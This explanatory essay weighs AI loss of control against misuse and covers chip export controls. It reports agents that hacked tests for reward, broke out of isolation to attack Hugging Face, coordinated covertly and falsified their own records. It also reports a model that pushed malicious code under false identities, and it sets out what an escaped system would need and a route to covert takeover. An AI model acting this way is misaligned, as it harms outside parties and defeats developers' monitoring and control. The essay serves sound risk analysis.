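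An "aim" here is any outcome that a system's behaviour steadily works towards. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or malicious. There is strong evidence that training produces unintended behaviour, and some evidence that this behaviour includes acquiring access. It is disputed whether today's systems have lasting aims of their own, and the claim that an AI system could take control permanently is a forecast.

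### What rewards teach

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. A developer may want a working program, but the computer that scores the attempts can only check whether the program passes certain tests. If a model passes by tampering with the tests, training strengthens the tampering too. Researchers call this reward hacking. About ten years ago, a system meant to win a boat race learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the course.

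Current models do this in more elaborate ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one OpenAI training run increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software, but instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on, as we would expect if the rewards were strengthening it.

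When a model cheats, it is harder to tell what it has learned. It may have learned a habit that appears only in tasks like those it trained on, or a general tendency to get a high score by any means. Both would look the same during training, but the general tendency would be much more dangerous in a system with access to a company's network.

### Why resources help with almost anything

AI systems with very different final aims would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and resisting correction. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a system that proves theorems and one that runs a shop can both do more with extra computers, and neither can do anything after someone switches it off.

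Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives it the best chance of completing a task. It has a 60 per cent chance using permitted means. If it first breaks into another computer, it has a 90 per cent chance if it isn't caught and no chance if it is. Breaking in gives better odds as long as the risk of being caught is below one in three, because two-thirds of 90 per cent is 60 per cent. If the task is impossible by permitted means, breaking in gives better odds unless the agent is certain to be caught. Good but imperfect monitoring can therefore deter such an agent from breaking in only if it has some chance of completing the task by permitted means.

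The argument is weaker for modest aims. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday gains nothing from owning a data centre next year, and an agent that gives weight to its instructions as well as to success may accept failure rather than disobey them. A system would seek lasting control only if its aim extended far into the future or could always be achieved more fully. Developers do not deliberately train systems to have such aims, though they are training agents to persist through longer and longer tasks.

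### Half a million copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware averages about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If the finished model needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, which corresponds to about a trillion weights in use, the same hardware can produce about 29 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 580,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, which together would write as much in an hour as one copy would in 66 years.

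This estimate assumes that the chips work as fast when they run the model as when they train it, that each token takes only the minimum arithmetic, and that the developer uses the whole cluster to run copies. The real number would be lower. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Agents on long tasks also have to store a lot of earlier text, which takes up memory and adds work for every new token. If these losses cut output to a tenth, about 58,000 copies could run, though paying customers would normally use much of that capacity.

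Compute growth raises the number of copies further. A cluster five times as powerful could run five times as many copies of the old model. If the developer used the larger cluster to train a new model in the same 100 days, following the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, the new model would be about 2.1 times as large. The larger cluster could then run about 2.4 times as many copies of the new model as the original cluster could run of the old one.

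Rare behaviour becomes likely when a developer runs many agents. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its test environment, a developer that runs 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, they can escape without the same skill or luck. But all the agents depend on hardware that the developer can switch off.

### What a system would need to survive on its own

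To keep running outside its developer's control, a system would need a copy of its weights, hardware to run them on, money to pay for the hardware, and some way to resist shutdown.

An AI model's weights are small enough to move over a network. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit a second. Anyone can download those models, but a closed model would have to get its weights past the developer's security.

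An escaped system would also need little hardware, because running a finished model takes only a few chips. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a terabyte of weights and, at a tenth of peak speed, could run about 16 copies of the trillion-weight model, each writing 50 tokens a second. The system would therefore lose nearly all the advantage of running many copies until it acquired far more chips. Hijacked home computers would be a poor substitute, because a model too large for any one of them would have to be split across machines that exchange data over slow connections.

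If chips cost $2 an hour to rent, sixteen would cost about $280,000 a year. An AI system might earn that by selling its work, or it could avoid paying by using stolen access keys. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's records ran a month-long campaign on keys stolen from other customers. There is little public evidence on how much money a system could earn and keep without a human accomplice.

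Resistance to shutdown is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the system would have to survive after people started looking for it. The best assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

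The podcaster Robert Wiblin, in his account of the METR study, says that rogue AI agents might, for example, try to acquire more compute. An AI may find it easier to hide inside a company than to escape, because it would not need money or a hidden server. The company would be paying for the hardware without knowing what ran on it.

METR's study was a pilot, and its rules only weakly guaranteed openness. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and it could redact that information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant. Its assessment ended four months before agents at one of the four companies broke into another firm.

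### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet, broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

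The first sign came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone during a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access later that month, but the leaders of the July security response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its tests.

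By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, and by the next morning they had spread through much of its infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company struggled to use closed models for its defence and turned to a Chinese open-weight model. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) discusses this irony. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

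Meanwhile, agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI finally found them through a security alert on 19 July, and two days later it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customers.

### OpenAI's explanation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not make progress were the ones looking for help and ways to cheat.

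Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the flaws. But they had read about the test online and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each string. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the strings were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

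OpenAI identifies four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It believes the communication began because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. In one exchange, an agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorise this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

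OpenAI also admits that it had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found in tests that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could cut a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It calculates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it improved its monitors after studying this incident. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions.

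### The independent review

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and took no payment. An internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, for about 5 per cent.

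Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large budget assigned tasks to hundreds of others. That agent had received notes from an earlier agent with the same ExploitGym task. The reviewers doubt that a single agent of similar ability could have done what the group did, even if it had run for a long time.

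The reviewers used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally. Twenty-one mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the reviewers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

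Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. More often they noted the problem and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human plot with hundreds of members would probably have leaked, but the reviewers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some saw no way to do it, and others did not treat it as part of their task.

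At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries. The false entries the reviewers found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, and the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But falsifying a record to fool a scorer can also mislead a human investigator.

The review has serious limits. OpenAI agreed on the questions and dates with the reviewers and could redact private information. Most of the evidence came from 7 to 13 July, so the review did not cover the earlier training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The records were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

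### The British test of Mythos 5

A second case came to light the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

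In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July.

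AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising under those conditions. In some runs, a configuration error also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

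The model may have believed that the people it targeted were part of a simulation. That was a reasonable possibility in four other incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In those incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the Mythos 5 case, AISI could not yet tell when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, and the results of AISI's early analysis were mixed.

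### Test scores or power?

Sceptics accept that the July agents behaved badly but deny that the agents were trying to take control. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner endorses calling them "means-misaligned, not ends-misaligned", because they used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had been given. They were loose for days and, as far as anyone knows, were only trying to pass a test. The researcher Herbie Bradley, whom ndurner cites, adds that reward hacking does not imply instrumental convergence.

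The independent review further supports this view. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive towards self-preservation. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents reported the problem and waited. On 12 July many of the leading agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. They had made no effective preparations to survive this, and the attack soon faded.

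The main reply is that, under the argument for loss of control, a system will seek access and resources because they help with something else, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. The July agents did this when they were only trying to get a test score. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The agents that ended their runs also fit this reply better than they first seem to. Many expected to fail anyway, and a system made of many copies can continue its project without preserving any particular one, as happened here.

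The sceptics are right that none of this demonstrates a lasting aim. The agents had a task, a budget and an end point, and there is no good evidence that they would have kept going without them. But the incident counts against the hope that a system with an ordinary goal will stay within ordinary limits. An agent trying to keep the electricity on could do far more damage than one trying to pass an exam, even if neither aims to rule anyone.

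The distinction also affects the remedy. If the problem is mainly the means agents use, developers can reward them for reporting that a task is impossible and penalise them for cheating, as OpenAI now plans to do. This should help if training reduces the tendency to cheat itself, but it could make matters worse if models learn only to avoid cheating that graders can see.

### From a break-in to lasting control

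Taking control of a country would require far more than breaking into a company. In one possible route, AI agents inside an AI developer set up a covert deployment and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then tamper with the training of newer models so that those models cooperate. Meanwhile, the company keeps adding compute and hands over more of its research and security work to AI. If governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models, the covert deployment could eventually use those models to seize power.

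Every stage of this could fail. The agents would have to stay hidden for months and cooperate across different models while people and other AI systems looked for them. They would also depend on people to run power stations and chip factories until robots could do that work. The July agents were poor at hiding. They crashed a service, argued on a message board and set off alarms, but they still remained active for weeks because OpenAI missed the early signs.

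A failed attempt to take control could still leave a lasting problem if the system had already spread. Barnett considers the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone. The authorities would have to find and control the small clusters that could run it, which is much harder than watching the large ones that could train it.

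Developers can halt work on a system they don't trust. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI says this work has delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

A model can do better on a test without being safer. If a new model attacks outsiders less often in a test than its predecessor did, it may be better behaved in general, or it may behave well only when it recognises a test.

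Models that companies keep internal may be even harder to control. In the Axios report on the debate over internal-only models, Mills also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had found their strongest systems hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these systems could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. These accounts are anonymous and lack published measurements, but they come from people close to the systems. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

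## Is misuse or loss of control the greater danger, and do they call for the same response?

Misuse is the better-documented danger, since criminals and spies already use AI to steal data and break into networks. Loss of control has done much less harm so far, but its worst case is larger, because a system that permanently escaped human control could leave nobody able to undo the harm. People who rank the two dangers differently often agree on this but disagree about how likely the worst case is and how soon it could come.

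| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | A person, group or government | Possibly nobody |
| How many could cause it? | Anyone with access to a capable enough model | At first, only the few developers with the strongest systems |
| Do warning signs come first? | Usually in hacking, perhaps not in biology | Probably, but a capable system could hide them |
| Does it need the newest model? | Often not | Probably, for a lasting takeover |
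| What does more compute do? | Produces dangerous skills, which later become cheap | Makes the system more capable and lets it run more copies |
| Can people undo it? | Most damage to computers, yes; a pandemic, no | A small escape, perhaps; a takeover, no |

An attacker may not need a general-purpose model. In 2022 researchers changed the objective of a system for designing medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount. Somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, but no limit on frontier training would have prevented the design step. A lasting takeover, by contrast, would require a system that could outwit everyone trying to stop it, so the first such system would probably be among the strongest in existence.

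Warning signs are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it then behaved worse. A criminal gang may also hide its plans, but it usually cannot hide the results of its earlier attacks.

Compute also affects the two dangers differently. On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak argues that if intelligence scales with compute, and well-meaning people have much more compute than attackers, defenders can win many contests that would otherwise favour the attacker. That advantage would help against a gang with a few rented chips, but not against a misaligned model at a large developer, because the model would be running on the defenders' own hardware.

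### Those who put loss of control first

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, devoted the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto to the danger of an AI takeover. In a takeover, as he describes it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

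Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence built in that year would take over.

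Christiano's reason is that the available methods are too weak. He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few model generations, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. These are one expert's judgements about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked against a track record. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the interview as a private citizen.

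Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts that a ruler such as Vladimir Putin could give an AI system harmful goals. But he thinks the danger would remain "even if it's not a bad actor", according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a cleverer one would realise that people wanted the reduction for their own benefit. He still worries that a system much smarter than us would often take control because that is how to get things done.

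Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They argue that developers cannot reliably choose the goals a system ends up with, and that humanity would not get a second try after failing with a superintelligence. If they are right, such a system would be deadly no matter who had it, so keeping it from criminals or rival states would not save anyone.

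Amodei thinks this kind of argument is plausible but doesn't prove its conclusion. It depends on a model single-mindedly pursuing a narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. Amodei takes seriously a more modest version, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and destructive, and the damage grows as models become more capable.

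### Those who put misuse first, and those who doubt both

Bill Gates is more worried about misuse than loss of control. In January 2026 he wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon is now a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Bill Gates* reports that he expects the two biggest challenges of the next decade to be bad actors' use of AI and disruption of the job market, a list that omits loss of control.

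The case for ranking misuse above loss of control is that misuse requires fewer new things to go wrong. Some people already want to kill on a large scale, whereas an AI system would first have to acquire a dangerous aim. Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would benefit most from AI's help may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that a major attack is a serious risk across millions of users over several years.

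Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics who expect AI to spread slowly, doubt that either danger will become catastrophic if societies invest in ordinary defences. A blunter argument against loss of control, which Amodei attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that a system trained to follow instructions has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, so it is hard to claim that systems never do dangerous things unprompted. But someone who accepts this can still doubt that such behaviour will lead to a takeover.

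The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers both dangers without ranking them. It treats malicious use as a separate category and loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Experts' views on loss of control vary widely, and ASIS International notes that some consider it implausible. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the report found that current systems showed at most early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control. The break-in came five months later, so that finding now understates current systems' abilities. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

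Amodei takes both dangers seriously, and his position on how fast to proceed changed during 2026. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to slow down because of the July break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents more capable than those in July, but no worse behaved, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

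### What forecasts show

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in the largest survey of the field. Some respondents gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Others gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so the difference shows how unstable such answers are.

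When asked about levels of concern, the survey's respondents ranked misuse above loss of control. Seventy-three per cent thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among their top five worries.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) to estimate the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 12 per cent among experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, the medians were 3 and 0.8 per cent. These figures compare misuse with loss of control only roughly, because an engineered pandemic need not involve AI and the AI category was not limited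 to loss of control. Both groups rated AI the more likely cause, but the gap between the two groups' estimates for AI was larger than the gap either group put between AI and pathogens.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is more useful for policy. Forty-six experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. They raised it to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 soon did. With safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. Over ten years, those measures would reduce the chance of such an epidemic from about 14 per cent to about 4 per cent. The experts thus expected known measures to remove most of the added risk, whereas Christiano knows of no method he would trust to control a superintelligence.

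Loss of control could still be the greater danger at a much lower probability than Christiano's. If a takeover next year had only a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths, compared with 15,000 for a 1.5 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. But the first figure depends on a small probability that nobody can measure, which is why many people refuse to set priorities this way. A cheap measure that would probably prevent an epidemic may also be a better use of resources than an expensive one that might not prevent a takeover.

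### Restrict users, halt training or publish the weights?

Restricting who can use a model reduces misuse, because fewer people can direct it at a target. But a misaligned model could cause harm from inside its developer's data centre even if it had no customers. Restrictions may even make its faults harder to find, since fewer outsiders see how it behaves.

A halt to training would prevent new models from adding to either danger, but existing models would remain in use. Christiano wants developers to slow down at once, which he describes as "not training GPT-7", until they have better ways to slow down later. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his fear that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wants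 AI companies to stop work on better algorithms right now. Unless a halt also covered chip production, developers would have far more hardware when it ended and could make a larger jump in their first new training run.

Delaying advanced AI could lead to many preventable deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to three million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. This assumes that developers use the year to make AI safer and that nobody less careful catches up.

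In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believes careful developers can build it safely. He proposes speed limits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. Hinton also wants independent evaluators, and he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. So even someone who fears loss of control most need not favour a halt.

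Publishing a model's weights has nearly the opposite effect to restricting who can use it. Outside researchers could examine the model's internals and repeat experiments like Anthropic's, which require more than sending it questions. But every attacker would also get a copy that nobody could recall. For models with dangerous skills, evaluators with access inside the company can do much of the same safety research without that risk, if the company cannot choose what they see or publish. The case for open release is better for weaker models, though their faults may not be the ones that matter in stronger systems.

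### Stolen Heron and misaligned Heron

These measures can be compared in two cases involving Heron, the hypothetical model that finds flaws in the software that runs electricity networks. In the first, Heron does whatever its user wants, and the extortion gang has stolen a copy. In the second, its developer has guarded it well, but Heron has learned to keep the power on no matter what harm this causes, and to hide that aim during tests.

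| Measure | Obedient Heron, stolen by the gang | Misaligned Heron, still with its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | No help, because the gang has its own copy | No help, because Heron needs no customers |
| Securing the weights | Could have prevented the theft, but is now too late | Makes escape harder, but not sabotage from inside |
| Further safety training | No help, because the gang can undo it | Helps if it changes Heron's aim as well as its test results |
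| Inspecting the model's internals | No help | Might reveal the hidden aim |
| Monitoring and a way to shut it down | No help, because the developer can't reach the copy | Strong protection, if Heron can't tamper with them |
| Restricting chips | Limits how many copies the gang can run | Little help, because the developer already has the chips |
| Fixing the grid's software | Strong protection | Strong protection |
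| Halting new training | Too late for Heron, but prevents a stronger successor | Too late for Heron, but prevents a stronger successor |

Once Heron exists, fixing the grid's software is the only measure here that gives strong protection in both cases. Screening DNA orders is a close equivalent in biology, since a terrorist and a misaligned system would both need somebody to make the material. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He noted that, as of January 2026, American suppliers were still not federally required to screen orders.

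The developer of a misaligned Heron would probably have to use other AI systems to monitor it, because people could not review everything it did. Barak is fairly optimistic about this because he thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they may misread a task or pursue it by forbidden means, but do not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. A monitor with a different task should therefore have no reason to collude with the model it watches. Amodei is less confident that AI systems can keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and they may all fail together.

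The July break-in supports parts of both views. The agents' misconduct stayed close to their test, as Barak would expect, but they also adopted one another's goals. None of them was assigned to monitor the others, so the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would have joined in.

Reducing one danger can also increase the other. If the developer trained Heron to obey its operator perfectly, the engineers could shut it down without it resisting, but a stolen copy would obey the gang just as completely.

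### When one danger leads to the other

Misuse can lead to loss of control. A person could release an uncontrolled system on purpose, as the creator of ChaosGPT tried to do, or lose control of one during an attack. Suppose a government builds agents that copy themselves through a rival's network, with instructions to stay inside it. To run on weaker computers, the agents make smaller versions of themselves, and a few of these lose the instruction. Those few can spread to any machine they reach, so they soon outnumber the others. The government can't call them back, and the attack grows larger than anyone intended.

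A misaligned system could also recruit people. Christiano points out that it could exploit existing conflicts, offering help to one side or turning the sides against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI, a government abusing its powers or a company abusing its technology. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI system creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. Barak finds this less realistic than a gradual loss of control as successive models become more capable and less trustworthy. Still, the story shows why defences against biological terrorism could also matter against a misaligned system.

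Fear of what a rival might do with AI can push a country to build systems it does not trust. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. It must then choose between continuing anyway and letting the adversary go ahead alone. He therefore wants companies to secure their weights and research secrets before they improve their algorithms further. Besides enabling misuse, theft would make a model's original developer less willing to stop if the model turned out to be misaligned.

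Amodei hopes to avoid the same choice by denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. Democracies could then use a lead of a few years to develop AI more carefully. This would reduce the risk of losing control only if the restrictions slowed those states down and the leading companies spent the extra time on safety instead of extending their lead.

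## Can governments control who gets the chips?

To hold back a rival state's AI, a government needs something it can find and withhold. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power suits this purpose because it has four properties that data and algorithms lack.

Computing power is detectable, since a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse a buyer and a chip in one data centre can't be used by another. It is quantifiable, because anyone who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can calculate the most computation it could do in a month. It also comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print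 the chips' finest patterns. Rules that bind these firms therefore cover most of the world's supply.

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so a government can't withhold them the way it can withhold chips. Data is also hard to measure usefully, because a small collection of good scientific writing may be worth more than a huge collection of advertisements.

The four properties are strongest for large numbers of new chips. Satellites cannot pick out a single server. After a sale, when most problems with export controls have occurred, the government has to rely on inspections or the owner's honesty.

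### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia designed and sold two with slower connections, the A800 and H800. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the licence requirement to both chips. The revised controls also applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

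In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the agency issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for China. It also controlled exports of some model weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But the administration left most of the rule in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

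The United States then loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips and does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, though it has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption that it would deny licences for such sales and introduced case-by-case review.

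The conditions in the Federal Register limit a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to users in the United States. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send 500,000 to China, which together would have about a third of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre. The Chinese buyer must also check who its customers are and keep out unauthorised remote users. This condition is hard to enforce because the buyer's own staff apply it, in a country where American inspectors have little access.

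### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one in Malaysia over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the export-control agency decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud is not an export. No hardware or software crosses a border, so the sale did not need an export license.

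A rule in force since 19 November 2026 leaves most of the old interpretation in place but adds a condition to the export of the chip itself. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The condition still applies after the export. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later provides "significant" compute to Chinese ones, it needs a licence for the change.

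Compute counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

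At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 52 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rule should keep Chinese developers from training a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. A run the size of Qwen3-235B's would take six months. Even at a tenth of peak speed, the same chips could then run about 17,000 agents on the finished model, each writing 100 tokens a second. And since the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a company could apparently rent just under it from several unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well for running many separate copies.

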